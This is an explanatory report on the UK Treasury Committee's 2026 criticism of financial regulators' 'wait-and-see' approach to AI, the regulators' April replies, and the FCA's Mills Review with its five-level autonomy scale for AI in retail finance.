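# MPs' criticism of UK financial regulators over AI, and how the Mills Review answered it

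## The committee, the regulators and the rules already in force

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. On 6 July 2026 it published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail financial services to 2030 and beyond. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* said the review "follows MPs' criticism of regulators". The MPs were members of the Treasury Committee, the cross-party House of Commons committee that examines HM Treasury (the UK's finance ministry) and the bodies linked to it. Dame Meg Hillier chairs the committee.

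On 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (the January report). The MPs wrote that the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. A week later the FCA announced the Mills Review, which the Committee had no power to require.

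### What a select committee can do

The House of Commons has a select committee for each government department, and the Treasury Committee covers the Treasury. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, each has up to 11 members, who choose their own lines of inquiry and examine the department's spending, policies and administration. Only backbenchers may sit on these committees. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that this excludes ministers, whips and anyone else on the government payroll, but not former ministers.

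An inquiry usually starts with terms of reference and an open invitation to send written evidence. The MPs then question witnesses in person and write a report with recommendations to the government or another organisation, such as a regulator. The chair normally tries to get every member to agree to the report, because a unanimous report is harder for ministers to dismiss as party politics.

The government has committed to replying to each committee report within 60 days, though the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. According to UK Parliament, bodies outside government, such as the Bank of England, reply for themselves. The January report therefore received separate replies from HM Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. The Committee published them together on 16 April 2026, 86 days after the report.

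The obligation extends to little more than replying. A committee can "send for persons, papers and records", but it cannot compel a minister to attend, and the Institute for Government says it is generally accepted that committees cannot enforce even the powers they have. They also cannot instruct a regulator. Acts of Parliament set the duties of the FCA and the Bank, and a committee's recommendation does not change those duties. The January report often uses the word "must", for example in recommending that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests for AI, but the word has no legal force.

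The MPs do have publicity, and they can call the same people back, so a regulator that ignores a recommendation can expect to explain itself in public some months later. Such questioning can do damage, as when Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in April 2018 after inadvertently misleading the Home Affairs Committee over the Windrush scandal. The heads of the financial regulators appear before the Treasury Committee regularly, and the questions range widely. Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the MPs pressed the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, on the coming review of how the FCA handles whistleblowers.

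### Who is responsible for what

The January report criticises the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury together for a shared failing, although their jobs are quite different. The MPs made several recommendations that only one of the three could carry out.

The FCA regulates the conduct of financial firms, from high-street banks to one-person mortgage brokers. It writes the rules on how they sell, lend, advise and handle complaints, and can fine them for breaking those rules. It also authorises the firms that it alone regulates, including mortgage brokers. Most of the ways AI might harm an individual customer fall within the FCA's remit.

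The Bank of England oversees the safety of financial firms through its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority. The PRA authorises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms, with the FCA's consent, and checks that they have enough capital and good enough controls to survive their own mistakes. A large bank answers to both regulators, sometimes about the same software. For example, if it uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the FCA will want to know whether the model treats applicants fairly, and the PRA will want to know whether it is approving so many bad loans that the bank could get into trouble.

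Within the Bank sits the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, including ones that no single firm would notice from the inside. It can direct the regulators to act in certain areas and can make recommendations to them and to HM Treasury. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described its work on AI in the Bank's reply to the MPs. Since April 2025, wrote Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Financial Policy Committee has concentrated on four things:

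- the use of AI in the core financial decisions of banks and insurers
- the use of AI in financial markets
- the operational risks that come with relying on AI service providers
- the changing threat of cyber attack

HM Treasury is a government department under ministers and does not supervise firms. It prepares the legislation that sets which activities need FCA authorisation (the regulatory perimeter), and it decides which outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, the regulators may oversee under the Critical Third Parties Regime. The FCA can only advise on these decisions, so the Mills Review, a report to the FCA's Board, could at most recommend that others act.

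### Rules written for any technology

When the MPs reported, the UK had no financial regulation specific to AI. The regulators relied on rules that apply to a firm whatever tools it uses, an approach the Bank calls "technology-agnostic". A firm that misleads a customer breaks the same rule whether it does so through a clerk, a leaflet or a chatbot.

In 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a joint discussion paper on how their rules applied to AI and how those rules might need to change. Breeden told the Committee that many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to safe and responsible adoption, although the feedback also showed demand for live guidance or examples of good practice, and concern about firms' growing use of third-party models and data. These responses are useful evidence on whether the rules hold firms back, but much weaker evidence on whether they protect customers, which was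 closer to what the MPs wanted to know.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority issued model risk management principles for banks, covering how a bank should keep track of the models it depends on, test them independently and monitor them in use. Like the other rules, the principles are technology-agnostic, but Breeden says that their drafters "deliberately included factors relevant to the use of AI models". They concern the soundness of the bank, and two other sets of rules matter more for customers.

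The first is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA brought into force in July 2023 for products then on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks at the results in four areas: the design of products, their price and value, customers' understanding of what they are told, and the support they get afterwards. The firm must also monitor those results, and it can't defend poor ones by showing that it followed a set procedure.

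Suppose a bank moves part of its telephone service to an AI chatbot. A customer who has just lost her job tells it that she cannot make next month's loan payment. The chatbot sends her a link to a page about budgeting and never passes her to the team that could have agreed a lower payment. She misses the payment and the bank adds a charge. The bank has very probably fallen short of the Consumer Duty's requirements on customer support, even though the Duty has no provision about chatbots, and it could not excuse itself by blaming the company that supplied the software. It should also have been checking whether customers who reach the chatbot end up worse off than those who reach a person.

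The Senior Managers Regime makes individuals responsible for specific areas of a firm's business, which are set out in a written statement for each senior manager. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other authorised firms. When a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager personally if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

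Suppose the bank uses an AI model to decide credit card applications, and after an update the model begins to turn down people with irregular incomes who would have repaid. Although nobody at the bank chose this, the regulator can still question the executive whose statement covers the model, perhaps the chief risk officer, about who tested the update, what the monitoring showed and how soon anyone acted on it. An executive with good answers is probably safe. But it is unclear how well an executive needs to understand the model to meet the "reasonable" standard, when even its developers may struggle to explain its individual decisions. This was one of the points the MPs wanted the FCA to spell out.

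### How many firms use AI

The MPs said that 75% of UK financial firms use AI. The figure comes from a survey by the two regulators, published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that 118 firms took part, that a further 10% expected to adopt AI within three years, and that 95% of insurers already used it. The overall figure in the 2022 edition was 58%.

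The 75% figure was 14 months old by the time of the January report. The Bank of England and the FCA published a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms replied and 86% of them were using AI.

| Survey | Responding firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 58% |
| 2024 | 75% |
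| 2026 | 86% |

The direction is surely right, but the size of each step is less certain. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and survey scope limit direct comparison. Taking part was also voluntary, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), in which the law firm Burges Salmon encouraged all firms to respond while the survey was open. Firms with an AI programme to describe may have been more likely to do so.

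A government survey in early 2025 produced a far lower figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the whole economy. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* attributes the gap between the surveys largely to firm size, since adoption among larger firms was more than double that among smaller ones. The department also counted property businesses, which the Bank and the FCA do not survey. So "75% of firms" is best read as three quarters of the firms that answered the regulators, many of them large, rather than three quarters of all brokers and advisers in the country. This may not matter much for the MPs' purposes, because large firms have most of the customers.

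What a firm lets AI do is becoming a more interesting question than whether it uses AI at all. The 2026 survey covered AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions, such as making a payment, on behalf of a person or firm. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% said they had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. According to the breakdown in DIGIT, the same share, 80%, used agents for decision support, where a human still decides. It also shows that 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents that could start and finish a task with little human involvement at the time.

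Firms mostly used the agents for office work and writing code. 16% used them for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. For the most sensitive jobs (executing trades, initiating payments and approving outcomes for customers), no more than 9% of firms used agents or expected to within the year. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, drew the same conclusion about trading.

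Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. This fits poorly with a regulatory approach that relies on firms to monitor their own results. A bank that does not monitor its chatbot after launch will struggle to show that customers are getting good outcomes from it, and the executive responsible will struggle to show that they took reasonable steps.

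### Timeline

Most of the parliamentary dates below come from the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025), the public record of the inquiry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | The Treasury Committee opens its inquiry into AI in financial services |
| May to November 2025 | The Committee holds hearings |
| 17 September 2025 | The Committee writes to AI providers, whose replies follow on 9 October |
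| 20 January 2026 | The Committee publishes the January report |
| 27 January 2026 | The FCA announces the Mills Review |
| 1 April 2026 | The Bank of England sends the Committee its reply |
| 16 April 2026 | The Committee publishes the replies of HM Treasury, the Bank and the FCA (the April responses) |
| 6 July 2026 | The FCA publishes the Mills Review |
| 26 October 2026 | The Bank and the FCA publish their fourth survey of AI use |

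## The charge of waiting and seeing, and the authorities' defence

The Treasury Committee criticised the regulators after an inquiry that lasted almost a year. It received 84 written submissions, exchanged letters with six AI and cloud providers, and held four hearings.

| Hearing (2025) | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Trade bodies: UK Finance, the Association of British Insurers and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe |
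| 24 June | Academics: Sandra Wachter (Oxford), Galina Andreeva (Edinburgh) and Neil Lawrence (Cambridge) |
| 15 October | Jessica Rusu and David Geale of the FCA; Tom Mutton of the Bank of England and Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee |
| 4 November | Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, and two officials |

No consumer organisation appeared in person, so it fell mostly to the MPs and the academics to speak for customers.

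The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) lists nine members as attending the last of these hearings. Five were Labour (Dame Meg Hillier, Jim Dickson, John Grady, Dame Siobhain McDonagh and Catherine West), two were Conservative (Dame Harriett Baldwin and John Glen) and two were Liberal Democrat (Chris Coghlan and Bobby Dean). Four other Labour MPs (Rachel Blake, Lola McEvoy, Jeevun Sandher and Yuan Yang) had attended earlier sessions. Glen had held Rigby's job for four and a half years, and Rigby had been a member of the Committee.

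The Treasury Committee agreed its report on 14 January 2026. The minutes record no division, so no member forced a vote. Because the Committee has so many Labour MPs, it would be hard to dismiss the report as an opposition attack on a Labour government. The Committee's official record gives the publication date as 20 January, but the printed copy has 22 January.

### What the MPs pressed witnesses on

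Grady repeatedly asked whether the people running financial firms understand the models they use. At the first hearing, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for 7 May, Grady asked David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers whether company directors did. Otudeko talked about the Senior Managers Regime, then about the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing models. When Grady asked again, Otudeko said that directors understood the technology already in use, but that insurers were adopting generative AI (the kind that writes text or code) more slowly because they still had to learn its risks.

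The regulators were more candid when Grady raised the point with them in October. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that the Bank could never be certain that every institution fully understood the AI it used, and cited the regulators' own survey, in which only 34% of firms felt that they did. Geale said much the same about the roughly 50,000 firms that the FCA regulates, but added that a firm could not use "I did not understand it" as a defence.

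This reminded Coghlan of working as an auditor in New York in 2007 and checking a bank's models for collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that helped cause the financial crisis. Coghlan said that probably nobody at the bank understood the models except the mathematicians who built them. Hall accepted the comparison. Some institutions had lost heavily because they did not realise how much their models depended on one assumption, that American mortgages would not all default together. An AI model could have a similar hidden weakness, though Hall thought firms' exposure to this was "tiny" so far.

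Glen was more concerned with customers whom a firm might quietly screen out because they cost too much to serve. In May, Glen asked Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance what safeguards would work before a scandal broke and a whistleblower came forward. Mackintosh hoped that firms and regulators would detect such risks as they emerged, but said that regulators could go further if that was not enough, as in Europe, where the rules prohibit some uses of AI.

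McEvoy asked the trade bodies about AI that trades on financial markets. Mackintosh was not aware of any trading bots in use in the UK, while Amandeep Luther of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe said that AI was "actively being used in trading today". They were talking about different uses of AI. Luther explained that machine learning had helped firms to analyse data before a trade for at least a decade, but the decision to trade still followed fixed rules that people had written and tested.

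Other members raised broader concerns. Dean imagined a life insurer raising someone's premium because their step count had fallen, and asked who would tell Parliament when a legal use of AI raised an ethical problem. Geale replied that the FCA talks regularly to the Treasury and publishes a report on risks outside its remit. Baldwin asked whether the Bank's back-up plan for a cyber attack was pen and paper, and ended the October session unsure whether she was more or less worried than at the start. Sandher and Coghlan asked about jobs, which none of the Committee's three main recommendations covers.

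The exchange closest to the eventual charge also came in October. Hillier told the FCA and the Bank that they were clearly watching AI, then asked whether they were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". Geale answered that FCA supervisors are not coders and would not inspect a model, but would ask what the firm had designed it to do, what controls were in place and what had happened to customers. Hillier then asked about a model corrupted by one piece of bad data. Geale admitted that the FCA would probably not spot the corruption and would have to rely on seeing that the outcomes were wrong.

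Mutton then said that nobody could get to zero errors, so the Bank could not place all its emphasis on prevention and detection and also had to deal with "the impact of situations when they occur". The MPs quoted a shortened version of this answer in the January report. The full answer described a balance in which firms should have sound frameworks and accountable managers beforehand, and should also be ready to recover quickly when something fails. This is quite different from doing nothing until there is an accident.

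Three weeks later, Grady offered Rigby a blunter description. Grady said the Bank and the FCA seemed to "monitor AI developments for now, and then step in if something goes wrong", and asked whether the minister agreed. "Yes, we do," Rigby replied, arguing that the existing rules were flexible and already covered AI, and that being slow to adopt the technology was itself a risk. Rigby was endorsing the policy, not admitting a fault, but still accepted on the record a description very like the one the MPs published 11 weeks later.

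### The conclusion and the recommendations

In its central conclusion, in paragraph 21 of the January report, the Committee first acknowledges the benefits of AI, then criticises the three authorities. Jones (2026) reported in *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* that the MPs found the authorities "not doing enough to manage the risks presented by the increased use of AI". The MPs said that by taking a "wait-and-see approach", the authorities were exposing consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm".

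In a more personal public statement, Hillier said that, based on the evidence she had seen, she did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident. She wanted the institutions to be more proactive.

The MPs made three main recommendations, two of which appear in BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*:

- The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI sets off.
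- The FCA should publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand it.
- HM Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers under the Critical Third Parties Regime by the end of 2026.

That morning, the government also announced that it had appointed two "champions" for AI in financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, who would report to Rigby. According to LBC, their job was to find ways to speed up safe adoption and remove barriers holding firms back. The MPs had asked for more protection, but the government's announcement was mainly about faster adoption.

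Members of the House of Lords also raised the issue, although the documented exchanges are questions, not accusations. In November 2025 a peer asked for the government's view of how AI lending and insurance decisions affect financial stability. Livermore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Treasury that the Financial Policy Committee was responsible for identifying such risks.

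### Whether the conclusion follows

The MPs' argument has four steps:

1. Most financial firms now use AI.
2. The evidence shows that this could seriously harm customers and the financial system.
3. The authorities mostly monitor developments, run small voluntary trials and rely on rules they wrote for any technology.
4. Therefore they are doing too little.

The regulators disagreed with the MPs about whether their own work was adequate. They did not dispute the adoption figures, which came from their own survey, or the risks. Mutton listed several risks unprompted at the start of the October hearing: cyber attacks, herding in markets, opaque models and dependence on outside suppliers.

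The trials are small. The FCA opened two schemes in summer 2025. In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms experiment with AI on artificial data, using software from the chip company Nvidia. AI Live Testing is for firms whose systems are further along. Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the example of a firm that wants to turn a typed chatbot into one that can hold a conversation. During testing, the firm would have to build in limits so that the chatbot declines to advise customers on their personal situations.

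More than 132 firms had applied to the sandbox by October 2025 and about 50 to live testing. Rusu said that the FCA had accepted around 30% of applicants to its innovation schemes over the previous four years. At that rate, the FCA would accept about 55 firms, or roughly one in every 900 it regulates. Dean asked whether more money would let in more firms. Rusu said not necessarily, because the FCA keeps the groups small so that it can pick useful projects, and it publishes the results for everyone else. This approach is sensible for running experiments, but it is poorly suited to finding bad practice because a firm that is careless with AI is unlikely to volunteer.

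The authorities had a better case for relying on existing rules. Rusu warned against writing new ones too soon, though she did not rule out that AI might one day need them. Other jurisdictions had classed lending decisions as a high-risk use of AI, yet the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers doing better when lenders used it. Hall added that general rules give firms certainty, because what the regulators expect of them does not change when the technology does. Geale, who told Grady "I think we have got the tools", gave the example of high-cost, short-term lending, where the FCA had already taken enforcement action when a firm did not understand its own algorithm and customers got poor outcomes.

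These are good arguments against a detailed AI rulebook, but the MPs had not recommended one. They wanted the FCA to explain existing rules, the regulators to apply an existing kind of test to a new danger, and the Treasury to use powers it had held since the previous year. A regulator could fully agree with Rusu about premature rules and still support all of these recommendations.

How far the existing rules can deal with AI depends partly on whether it creates new risks or enlarges familiar ones, which Hall called "the big question". The academics disagreed about this in June. Andreeva told the Treasury Committee that she saw old risks amplified and "nothing fundamentally different". Wachter thought some risks were new, especially generative AI's tendency to produce confident-sounding falsehoods. She also argued that even old problems such as bias appear differently in generative AI, so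 firms need different ways of detecting them. If Andreeva is right, the existing rules cover the right subjects, but firms' existing checks may still be inadequate for the larger risk.

The MPs' conclusion also rests on a judgement that acting too late would do more harm than acting too early. Rigby tended towards the opposite view. Hillier replied, in effect, that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Once insurers have collected detailed health data and sorted people into risk groups, Hillier told Rigby, changing the rules later would not make that data disappear. The MPs seem to have the stronger argument on the three recommendations, because unnecessary guidance or an unnecessary stress test would only waste some staff time, while failing to provide a necessary one would harm customers or markets.

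### The replies of April 2026

According to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026), all three authorities rejected the label. They argued that their rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk.

HM Treasury agreed with the MPs on the need to manage AI's risks well, but said that existing rules already require firms to do so. It supported safe adoption rather than adoption regardless of the risks, in Wiles's summary, and disputed that the framework was ineffective. The government had taken the same position in the Lords while preparing its reply. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*, a minister called the framework "capable of ensuring the effective regulation of the use of AI" and said that the regulators agreed.

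The Treasury's rejection of the "wait and see" label is hard to reconcile with Rigby's answer in November. The Treasury may have objected mainly to the tone, since "wait and see" sounds more negligent than "monitor for now, and then step in". It may also have felt that both phrases left out the rules already in force. But on new measures aimed at AI, the two phrases describe the same approach.

Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the FCA defended itself by citing extensive contact with industry over the previous 12 months, the Supercharged Sandbox it offered to any financial firm that wanted to experiment, and its 2024 AI Update on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. The FCA also expected the Mills Review, then under way, to add to its evidence.

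The Bank gave the fullest answer. In her letter of 1 April, Breeden wrote that the Bank did not agree with the "characterisation" and was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies". She described four years of work, from the 2022 discussion paper to the Financial Policy Committee's new request for more research on AI agents in payments and markets.

Much of this work involves talking to firms. In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium, in which public bodies and industry discuss how finance uses AI. Its members are studying four problems:

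- the concentration of AI supply in a few companies
- new uses that matter more for financial stability, such as trading and assessing credit risk
- the difficulty of explaining what generative AI does
- the chance that AI spreads trouble through markets faster

Breeden said that the Consortium would publish a report during 2026. The Bank also held three roundtables with banks and insurers late in 2025, mainly to learn what was holding back their use of AI and how the Bank could help. The Prudential Regulation Authority held two further sessions with chief risk officers on more technical matters, such as how to validate a model independently and monitor it in use.

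### How much of this was action

Breeden's letter and the summaries of the other two replies describe a lot of work, which is easier to understand when sorted by what it required of firms.

| Work | Authority | What it required of firms | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk management principles (2023) | Bank | Banks should test and monitor their models | Action |
| AI among the supervisory priorities for 2026 | Bank | Firms must answer supervisors' questions about AI | Action, though its force depends on the supervisor |
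| AI Update (2024) | FCA | Nothing new; it explains existing rules | Guidance |
| Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing | FCA | Nothing, unless a firm applies | Voluntary trial |
| Security guidance and cyber attack scenarios | Bank, with industry | Nothing; firms can use them in their own tests | Voluntary help |
| AI Consortium and roundtables | Bank, with the FCA in the Consortium | Nothing | Monitoring and discussion |
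| Survey of AI use every two years | Bank and FCA | Nothing; firms choose whether to reply | Monitoring |
| Gathering evidence on critical suppliers | HM Treasury | Nothing until it designates one | Preparation |

Only the measures in the top two rows put pressure on firms that had not volunteered. The principles predate the inquiry and cover only banks. The supervisory priority was new, but how much it achieves depends on what supervisors ask and what they do about the answers, which outsiders rarely see. Breeden also mentioned the Bank's own use of AI for forecasting and note-taking, which may well make the Bank more knowledgeable but does not protect customers' accounts.

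A taskforce of authorities and industry, which the Bank supports, has published an agreed division of security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two scenarios of AI-assisted cyber attacks for firms to rehearse. Firms that use this voluntary help will be better prepared. But the MPs' complaint was about what the authorities were making sure of, and firms do not have to rehearse the scenarios.

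The table probably understates what ordinary supervision achieves. In October, Geale told Glen that he was not aware of any concluded enforcement action over how clearly firms explain their decisions to customers. He then described how the FCA had pressed banks to be clearer about savings rates, after which many customers moved their money to better accounts. The FCA got the result it wanted without punishing anyone, so a count of fines or published AI initiatives would miss this kind of work.

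But Grady had asked specifically whether any of the four witnesses knew of a case in which a regulator had told a firm that its management was not on top of its AI. Geale knew of no such conversation, beyond the questions that the FCA asks larger firms about their plans. He thought this was because firms were being cautious, and the Senior Managers Regime gave them good reason to be. That explanation is plausible, but one would expect the same answer if the regulators were not looking very hard, and the October evidence does not settle which was the case.

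Breeden ended her letter by saying that, "far from" waiting and seeing, the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks". This answers a charge of ignoring AI, which the MPs had not made. An organisation can analyse a risk thoroughly and still be waiting to act on it. Her assurance that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified" suggests that, for new measures at least, it did not yet think action was justified. The "wait and see" label was therefore fairly accurate about measures aimed at AI, but unfair as an account of everything the authorities did, since their general rules were in force throughout.

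### Harm or only the risk of it

The witnesses from the Bank thought that AI had done little harm so far, which would strengthen the case for waiting. Mutton said that firms described roughly 70% of their uses of AI as low impact. Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, called the dangers to the whole system "hypothetical future worlds". Hall told Hillier that it was too early to recommend new powers because the AI that firms had adopted so far posed no systemic risk. On the treatment of customers, Geale cited FCA research on insurance that had found no evidence of systemic bias.

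The MPs could point to some real failures, but few that AI had clearly caused. The lender that misunderstood its algorithm had let customers down, though Geale distinguished that case from AI. In November, Baldwin raised a recent outage at Amazon Web Services that had stopped customers reaching one of their banks. That was a cloud failure, which showed how much banks depend on a few suppliers, not how AI behaves. The MPs therefore wrote of "potentially" serious harm in their report, as the evidence from the hearings did not support a firmer claim.

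The lack of visible harm offers limited reassurance, because the regulators' ways of detecting harm could miss it. Geale said that the FCA watches complaints, ombudsman cases and sales trends. These indicators work well when customers know that something has gone wrong. But when a model turns someone down for a loan or quotes them a high premium, they usually do not know what it would have offered somebody else and may never think to complain. The FCA can ask firms for that comparison, but it depends on firms having made it.

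By April 2026 the Bank's assessment had moved somewhat closer to the MPs' view. Breeden reported that firms had still not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as more firms planned to use it. Rigby had told the Committee in November that six months is "an absolute eternity" in AI. The regulators publish their survey of how firms use AI every two years.

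## The Mills Review and whether it was a reply to the MPs

The FCA was already running a longer study of AI when it replied to the MPs in April 2026, and it cited the study in its defence. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the study at the Board's request. He had earlier helped build the Consumer Duty, and by July 2026 he was calling himself "an almost former regulator".

### What the Board asked for

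The Board wanted to know how advances in AI could transform retail financial services (the savings accounts, loans, insurance, pensions and investments sold to the public) by 2030 and beyond. According to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*, the FCA's opening paper grouped its questions under four themes: how the technology might develop, how it would affect firms and markets, how consumers would behave, and how regulators should respond. The last theme included whether the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime were still fit for purpose.

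The remit left out wholesale markets, where banks and investment firms deal with each other, and the wider effects of AI on society. Computer Weekly's *FCA launches review as ‘non-human intelligence’ surpassing human reasoning is plausible* reported that the FCA would consider these only if they affected retail services indirectly. This limited how far the review could answer the MPs. Of the three main recommendations in their January report, only the request for guidance fell squarely within Mills's remit. The proposed stress tests were largely about market shocks, and only HM Treasury could designate critical suppliers.

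The review accepted contributions for about four weeks, from 26 January to 24 February, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, reports drawing on 140 written submissions, as well as meetings, panels and roundtables in the UK and abroad. Consumer groups contributed, though none had appeared in person before the Treasury Committee.

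FCA researchers also ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March, and in late April Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults online. Of these, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that studied their accounts and made recommendations. The share fell to 30% for AI that could also act but asked permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acted alone on instructions or goals set in advance. The FCA equates that 20% to 11 million adults. Most respondents had never used such products, so the survey is better evidence that willingness falls as people give up control than of how many would actually use them.

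### Whether it "followed" the criticism

The MPs' January report can't have been the reason for the Mills Review, although Computer Weekly linked the review to the MPs' criticism when the FCA announced it in January and again when the FCA published it in July. Mills writes that he started in late 2025, and the Committee did not agree its report until 14 January 2026. The FCA also opened its call for views only six days after the report came out, which would have been hard to do without earlier preparation.

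The MPs' inquiry is a more plausible influence than their report. It had been running since February 2025, and the MPs questioned two FCA officials in October, shortly before or around the time Mills began. It is unclear whether the inquiry influenced the Board, and Mills mentions only the Board's request.

The FCA was aware of the connection. In announcing the review, it noted the Treasury Committee's interest in how it regulates, according to the law firm HFW. It also repeated that it intended to keep relying on its existing principles and not to add more rules. The FCA had therefore restated its position on the MPs' central complaint before it read any submissions, although in its own paper it asked whether two of the main parts of its existing framework were still fit for purpose.

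The FCA reasonably mentioned the review in its April reply, but the review would not report for another three months, so it was poor evidence that the FCA was already doing enough.

The 147-page published review does not mention the Treasury Committee, the January report or MPs, although it cites many other public bodies, including the Law Commission, the OECD and the government's AI Security Institute. Mills addresses his recommendations to the FCA's Board and Executive, who decide what to do with them. The review was therefore a separate project, not an attempt to rebut the MPs, and the FCA used it as part of its answer to Parliament. It can still be judged by how well it deals with the MPs' complaints.

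### The autonomy spectrum

Mills organises much of the review around a five-level scale of how much people leave to AI, which he credits to a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level's name describes the person's role, not the AI's. Level 3 is easy to misread because the "consultant" is the human, whom the AI consults.

Suppose a woman has £10,000 in a savings account that pays 1% interest, and other banks are offering 4%. Moving the money would earn her about £300 more a year. AI could help her in five ways:

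1. Operator: she asks a chatbot what "easy access" means or how her account works. She does everything else herself.
2. Collaborator: she and the AI compare accounts together. She tells it that she might need the money at short notice, and it narrows the list.
3. Consultant: the AI takes the lead. It draws up a plan for switching and asks for her preferences, but she decides whether to go ahead.
4. Approver: the AI fills in the application and prepares the transfer. Nothing happens until she approves it.
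5. Observer: the AI moves her money whenever it finds a better rate, within limits that she set in advance. She looks at a record of what it has done.

At level 1, the main danger is that the chatbot gives her a wrong answer. At levels 2 and 3, she may rely on it too much, and its suggestions start to resemble financial advice. At level 4, more depends on whether she and the firm set the permissions sensibly.

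Consent and compensation are harder to settle at level 5. Suppose the AI moves her savings into an account with a penalty for early withdrawal, and a month later she needs the money for a new boiler. She agreed to a set of limits, perhaps months earlier, but never saw this account, whereas at level 4 she would have had the chance to read the terms. She may not know whether to complain to her old bank, the new one or the company that made the AI.

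A service that is good for one saver could also cause trouble if millions used it. Mills cites an FCA estimate that around £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Some contributors told him that banks would become more fragile if AI could move deposits instantly, and that loans might become more expensive as banks paid more to keep savers. Mills says only that moving money continuously in this way could "in theory" change these markets. But he wants regulators to pay particular attention to building societies and other mutuals, some of which depend heavily on deposits.

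The same scale applies to work inside firms. At level 1 a programmer asks AI to explain some code, and at level 4 the AI writes and tests the code and an engineer approves each release. Mills found that most firms were still at levels 1 and 2, though some programmers were further along. Similarly, the regulators' October 2026 survey found only two firms with agents that could work largely alone.

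The spectrum is a good guide to the problems of delegation, but it misses other risks of adopting AI that matter for the MPs' concerns. Mills separates autonomy from automation, and says that adding AI to an already automatic process, such as assessing a loan application, has little effect on autonomy because the human's role has not changed. A bank could therefore replace a simple scoring formula with an AI model that is harder to explain or less fair, and start turning away different customers, while barely moving along the spectrum.

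### "Sound", but not equally so

Mills concludes that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound" and that the FCA should adapt it gradually rather than replace it. He then considers at which level each of five sets of rules becomes difficult to apply. These include the operational resilience rules, which require firms to keep their important services running through disruption, and the advice boundary, which separates regulated personal advice from general guidance.

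| Rules | Levels at which they work well | Harder to apply from | First serious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty | 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Advice boundary | 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Regulatory perimeter | 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Operational resilience | None | Level 1 | Level 4 |

Broadly, the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work until AI starts to act on its own. When a person makes the final decision, it is fairly clear who is accountable, and the firm can check what customers understood. Accountability and customer understanding are both much harder to show when AI makes thousands of small decisions over several months.

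The summary is wrong about the other three, especially the last two. A chatbot that makes personal recommendations is only level 3, and Mills already sees pressure on the regulatory perimeter there. Operational resilience becomes more complicated at level 1, because firms can come to depend on the same few AI suppliers even when their staff use AI only to summarise documents. Both problems exist now, and they closely match two of the MPs' concerns.

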